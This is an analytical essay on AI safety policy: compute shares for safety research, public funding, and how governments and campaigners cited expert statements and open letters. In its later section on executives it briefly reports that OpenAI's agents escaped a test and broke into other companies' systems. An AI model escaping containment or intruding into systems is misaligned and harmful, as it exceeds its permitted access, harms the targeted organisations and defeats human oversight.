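The best recent figure for a leading developer comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. To reach one third, the company would have to multiply that share by more than five.

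One week is a short sample, and Anthropic's staff had labelled the work on a best-effort basis. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company also warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model does. This matters because the *Science* paper proposed a third of the research *budget*, which includes salaries. A team of 50 people studying how a small model works might cost a lot in pay and very little in chips.

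To see how much difference salaries could make, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing power for research and $300 million on research staff. Safety gets 6% of the computing budget, or $60 million. If a fifth of the staff also work on safety, that adds another $60 million and brings safety's share of the total to 9.2%. If every researcher worked on safety, the share would still be only 28%, or $360 million out of $1.3 billion. With 6% of the computing power, safety could reach one third of the total only if the company spent at least 41 cents on staff for every dollar of computing power and all its researchers worked on safety.

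Anthropic's share is therefore almost certainly well below one third by any narrow definition of safety. Including work on "ethical use" would raise the figure, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

A 5% share also appears in a model by the economist Li Gan, but it is an assumption, not evidence of what companies spend. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to make it safer and 45% to serve customers. The 5% is a share of all computing power, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research alone. As a share of research, safety in Gan's model would get 5 points out of 55, or about 9%, which is one and a half times the share Anthropic reported.

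### Where the extra third would come from

Bengio and his co-authors did not say what companies should give up to do more safety research. Gan used a model to compare taking computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research. The model covers the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms top experts, which would last 18 months without any change of policy. In the model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power slows research by about 30%.

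Gan did not test the one-third demand, but the model's formulas show roughly what it would cost:

- If capabilities research pays, it falls from 50% to 36.7% of computing power and safety rises to 18.3%. Customers keep their 45%. The period then lasts almost 20 months instead of 18.
- If customers pay, capabilities research keeps its 50%, and safety needs 25% to make up a third of all research. Customers are left with 25%, and lose about a quarter of the value of the services they would have received during the period.

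In the second case, safety research has five times its original computing power, but knowledge about safety grows only about 60% faster. Gan assumed that half of learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because developers learn from models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Neither assumption comes from data. The result still illustrates a problem with any spending target, since a large increase in money can buy a much smaller increase in knowledge.

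The timing of safety work may matter as much as its share of computing power. In Gan's main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at the start, raising safety's share to a constant 14.8% at customers' expense lowers the chance to 58%. The best schedule Gan found with the same loss to customers lowers it to 51%. That schedule devotes more than a third of all computing power to safety at first and less later, because knowledge gained early protects people from then on. Bengio and his co-authors gave a single constant fraction, which is easier to remember and check.

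Others have continued to ask for fixed shares. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer ptd, proposed that companies promise a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models score 205 on ECI, an index of AI capabilities. The writer took the figure from nuclear power, where safety accounts for roughly 20–30% of the cost of building a plant. The comparison is loose, since a reactor's safety systems are equipment rather than research, but it at least gives a reason for the number.

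Governments have not adopted any such figure. Six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, promising to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not require the companies to devote any computing power to safety research.

### Public funders

The *Science* paper applied the same fraction to public funders, but they rarely report safety as a separate part of their AI spending. As a rough guide, the first awards from the National Science Foundation's programme came to $10.9 million. The foundation spent considerably more than $300 million on AI that year, so the awards were less than 4% of the total. Its other programmes also paid for work on robustness and privacy, so a broader definition of safety would raise the share.

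The share may well be higher in Britain, because the government built up a large safety institute while spending much less than America on AI research in general. But much of the institute's money pays its own staff to test models, and only part goes to universities. A fair comparison would need each country's full list of AI grants and a single definition of safety.

### Links to the documents

Only one funder's call, the Future of Life Institute's own call of 2015, is confirmed to cite a joint document, though the lack of other confirmed citations is only weak evidence against influence. Overlap in the people involved is much more common, but those people could have carried ideas in either direction.

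| Link | Programme | Basis for the link | Earlier origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a document | Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | The call opens with the letter | None known |
| Shares people | National Science Foundation programme, 2023 | Hendrycks announced it, then organised the Statement | Negotiations in 2022 |
| Shares people | OpenAI's 20% pledge and grants, 2023 | Altman and Sutskever signed the Statement | Existing alignment research |
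| Shares people | Safeguarded AI, 2024 | Bengio and Dalrymple | Outline from 2022 |
| Shares people | Canada's programme at CIFAR, 2024 | Bengio | None known |
| Shares people | Singapore's safety institute, 2024 | Staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus | Centre from 2022 |
| Shares people | Schmidt Sciences grants, 2025 | Belinsky, Bengio and Kolter | Began before the Singapore Consensus |
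| Shares people | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, 2025 | Russell and Nitzberg | Russell's centre, 2016 |
| Shares people | Alignment Project, 2025 | Bengio, Kolter and Shlegeris | The institute's own agenda |
| No visible link | AAAI alignment track, 2025 | | Safety track from 2022–23 |
| No visible link | SaTML, 2023 | | Planned before the Statement |
| No visible link | ICLR's "alignment" subject area, 2025 | | Safety already in the list |

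## Use of the documents by governments, companies and campaigns

Funders rarely cited the joint documents, but politicians began quoting the Statement on AI Risk within months, as the legitimacy hypothesis predicts. Politicians and campaigners have cited such texts to show that a danger is real and that experts agree about it, and to support particular findings or policies. A one-sentence statement is some evidence that a danger is real, much weaker evidence that experts agree about it, and almost no support for a particular finding or policy.

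### Evidence of a danger

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the whole Statement in her State of the Union Address on 13 September 2023. She used it to illustrate AI's "very real threats", then proposed a global body for AI like the IPCC. She also asked the European Parliament to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before the Statement was published.

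Three days earlier, von der Leyen had told Session III of the G20 that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were calling for regulation. If she meant the Statement on AI Risk, she overstated it, because it does not mention regulation. But she may have been thinking of Sam Altman, who had asked the US Senate for regulation in May.

Von der Leyen had quoted the 22-word Statement while asking for a law. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also quoted it in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* of 26 October, but was more cautious. He told listeners not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning of the risks. He announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed the expert panel that led to the International AI Safety Report, but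 declined to "rush to regulate".

Sunak probably had the idea before the Statement came out. He had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei six days earlier, on 24 May 2023, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In April, his government had also promised £100 million for its AI taskforce. But he could now cite the Statement's hundreds of signatories, which made it easier for a prime minister to talk about superintelligence without sounding eccentric.

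Press coverage dropped some of Sunak's caution. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed that comparison to him in its headline. He had correctly quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics, but the headline presented the risks as equal in scale, as the center's own press release had done.

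Before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak was also pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. He largely succeeded, as 28 countries acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the Bletchley Declaration. They did not cite the Statement or repeat its warning of extinction.

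In the US Senate, the Statement's signers mattered more than its text. Three of them, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were the witnesses at a hearing on 25 July 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal didn't refer to the Statement in his opening remarks, but he noted that "many more than just the three of you" had mentioned an existential threat, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He wanted a new agency, licences for high-risk development and independent audits. His Republican colleague Josh Hawley was more worried about workers, children and a few companies gaining too much power.

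The hearing shows that people who warned of extinction could get a respectful audience in Congress. It is weak evidence that signing the Statement got them that audience, because Amodei ran a leading AI company and the other two were famous computer scientists. Altman had testified before the same subcommittee two weeks before the Statement was published.

### Evidence of agreement

Campaigners for a treaty have relied on the Statement more heavily. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Their treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Anyone with more than the equivalent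 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues wrote that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. As evidence, they cited the Statement's signatures, remarks by Bengio and company leaders, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

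This evidence does not fully support the claim. The signatories did not mention misalignment, and some were mainly worried about weapons. Nobody knows how many people declined to sign. The survey result also means that 62% of respondents put the chance below 10%.

The claim may still be roughly right, because a researcher who puts the chance at 2% can also think the threat deserves attention. Field's survey would have been better evidence than the Statement, despite its small sample. In it, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

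But agreement that a threat deserves attention is a poor argument for this particular treaty. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Statement, and the treaty would stop their companies' largest training runs. To support the treaty, a reader who agrees with the Statement would also have to believe that researchers won't learn to align superintelligence in time, that governments could enforce a halt, and that a halt would do more good than harm. Scher and colleagues discussed enforcement at length and listed serious drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI. They gave only general reasons for their pessimism about alignment and did not try to defend it fully, although this is one of the main points on which experts disagree.

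In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) relied less on the Statement. They began by citing the signatures of leading researchers and three chief executives, then argued that developers should have to show that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. One illustrative limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control. Their case rests mostly on how regulators treat nuclear power and other dangerous industries, so it doesn't depend on the signatures. They described the signers as "acknowledging" the risk, a word that treats it as established. The paper is hardly an independent endorsement of the Statement, because David Krueger, one of its six authors, had helped promote the Statement.

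### Findings and policies

Citations of specific findings are easier to check, and some are wrong. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025) described a "growing consensus among experts" that the chance to deal with severe risks might close soon, and cited the International AI Safety Report as a warning that "near-future AI systems" might bring AI-enabled attacks, loss of control and large-scale effects on jobs.

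The list of risks is quoted accurately from the January 2025 report, but Bengio and his team did not apply it to near-future systems. They wrote that evidence of these risks was "gradually emerging" as AI became more capable, and that some experts thought such risks were "decades away". The press release left out this disagreement. It also described a panel of advisers from 30 countries as leading the report, when the panel only advised and Bengio had the final say. The RAISE Act may still be sensible, since a legislator can want safety plans for risks whose timing is uncertain.

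A similar problem arises with the 2023 pause letter and a bill in the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026, according to Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and other matters. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

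The drafters quoted the pause letter at length in the bill's findings, along with a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. They stated that experts and the heads of the major AI companies had "called for regulation and reasonable pauses". Of the four company heads they quoted in support, only Elon Musk had signed the pause letter. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would support slowing down if others did too, and the passage from Altman was about coordination and regulation. The letter proposed pausing the training of the most powerful models for six months, while the bill would stop construction indefinitely. Struckman and Kupiec found in interviews that some of the letter's signers did not want even a six-month pause.

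The drafters did not cite the 2023 Statement. It is a single sentence that asks for no particular policy, so it was probably less useful to them than a letter asking for a pause.

Congressman Brad Sherman, promoting his *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, described the pause letter as a warning about "self-aware" AI and a call to pause AI research. Its signatories did not mention self-awareness, and their proposed pause would have let most AI research continue. Gan used a joint document more carefully in his work on computing power. He cited the *Science* paper's demand for a third of research budgets only as an earlier proposal and based his results on his own model.

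The clearest example of an expert document leading to a law comes from California and does not involve the international texts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025. The legislature's next attempt, SB 53, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The California Legislature's *SB 53* names the expert group in its findings, and the Governor of California (2025) credited the group's report when he signed the bill that September. The Assembly's analysis refers to the wider debate only by mentioning catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of".

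The California experts' report had three advantages over the joint documents. The governor had asked for the experts' advice, the report contained recommendations, and it came out while legislators were working on a bill.

### The signing companies after 2023

The 2023 signatures did not commit the signers' companies to anything, and the companies soon took different positions on regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Google raised concerns about it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

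On one view, signing required no sacrifice from the executives. It improved their reputations, as critics had suspected, and left them free to oppose the first serious bill. On the other, it gave a useful argument to people who wanted more from them. Sunak used the developers' own warnings to justify testing their models, and Wasil and colleagues cited the chief executives before asking for binding limits on risk.

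Signatures on the Statement were convenient for critics, but comparing signers with non-signers suggests that the companies might well have faced the same demands without them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Blumenthal called "unspecific and unenforceable". None of Meta's leaders had signed the Statement. The drafters of the moratorium bill also found plenty of quotations from executives without using the Statement.

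The executives' position changed much more in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

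In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposals are far more specific than anything in the Statement, but the July break-in and the speed of progress explain this better than his signing the Statement three years earlier. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Musk, who supported the September call, had never signed the Statement.

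Competition helps explain why executives so often make their support for a slowdown conditional. Suppose two companies would each earn $4 billion if both raced ahead and $6 billion if both slowed down, because a slowdown would prevent costly accidents. If only one raced, it would earn $8 billion and its rival $1 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $4 billion. Both could sincerely sign a statement in favour of slowing down and still have the same incentive to race. A fine of more than $3 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did, but a regulator would need to be able to detect the racing.

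### Statements that asked for action

Later statements made more specific requests than the 2023 one. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce those limits. The following month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe, and "strong public buy-in". According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed it, including many who were not researchers.

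Employees of the leading AI companies published the third, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

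The open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026). Willison lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

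Some readers again thought the signers had asked for more than they had. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) made clear that they had asked for the means to slow it, which a signer could support without wanting a slowdown yet.

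The next table shows how the heads of the three companies and the two best-known academic signers responded to each text:

| Text | Main request | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Hinton and Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | None signed | Bengio signed |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | All signed | Both signed |
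| Red lines, September 2025 | International limits by the end of 2026 | None signed | Both signed |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions are met | None signed | Both signed |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government help to develop tools for a slowdown | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it | Outside the group it was written for |

The three executives who signed in May 2023 did not sign either of the 2025 statements. Some of their colleagues went further, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who signed the call for red lines. Some academics also accepted stronger demands over time. Hinton, for example, did not sign the pause letter but later supported a prohibition.

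How much a request would burden the companies seems to explain the executives' choices better than how specific it was. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a fairly specific request, but it asks the US government to do the work and doesn't require any company to stop anything. A prohibition on superintelligence would end a project that all three companies were pursuing. But an executive could also refuse for reasons other than self-interest, such as a sincere belief that a ban would be impossible to enforce or would leave the most careless developers in the lead.

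John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety had hoped to create common knowledge of experts' concern. Schulman's aim was more practical, because a company that knows its rivals would also accept a slowdown has less reason to fear proposing one.

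No study discussed here isolates the effect of any of these statements on policy or media attention. Hoes and Gilardi measured how readers responded to headlines about extinction, and Grunewald tracked online searches, but neither separated the effect of a statement from that of other news. Doing so is very difficult for the 2023 Statement because Hinton's departure from Google, Altman's Senate testimony and Sunak's meeting with the three executives all took place in the same month. A researcher could compare how often legislators mentioned extinction in the weeks before and after 30 May, but an increase might be a delayed response to any of those events.
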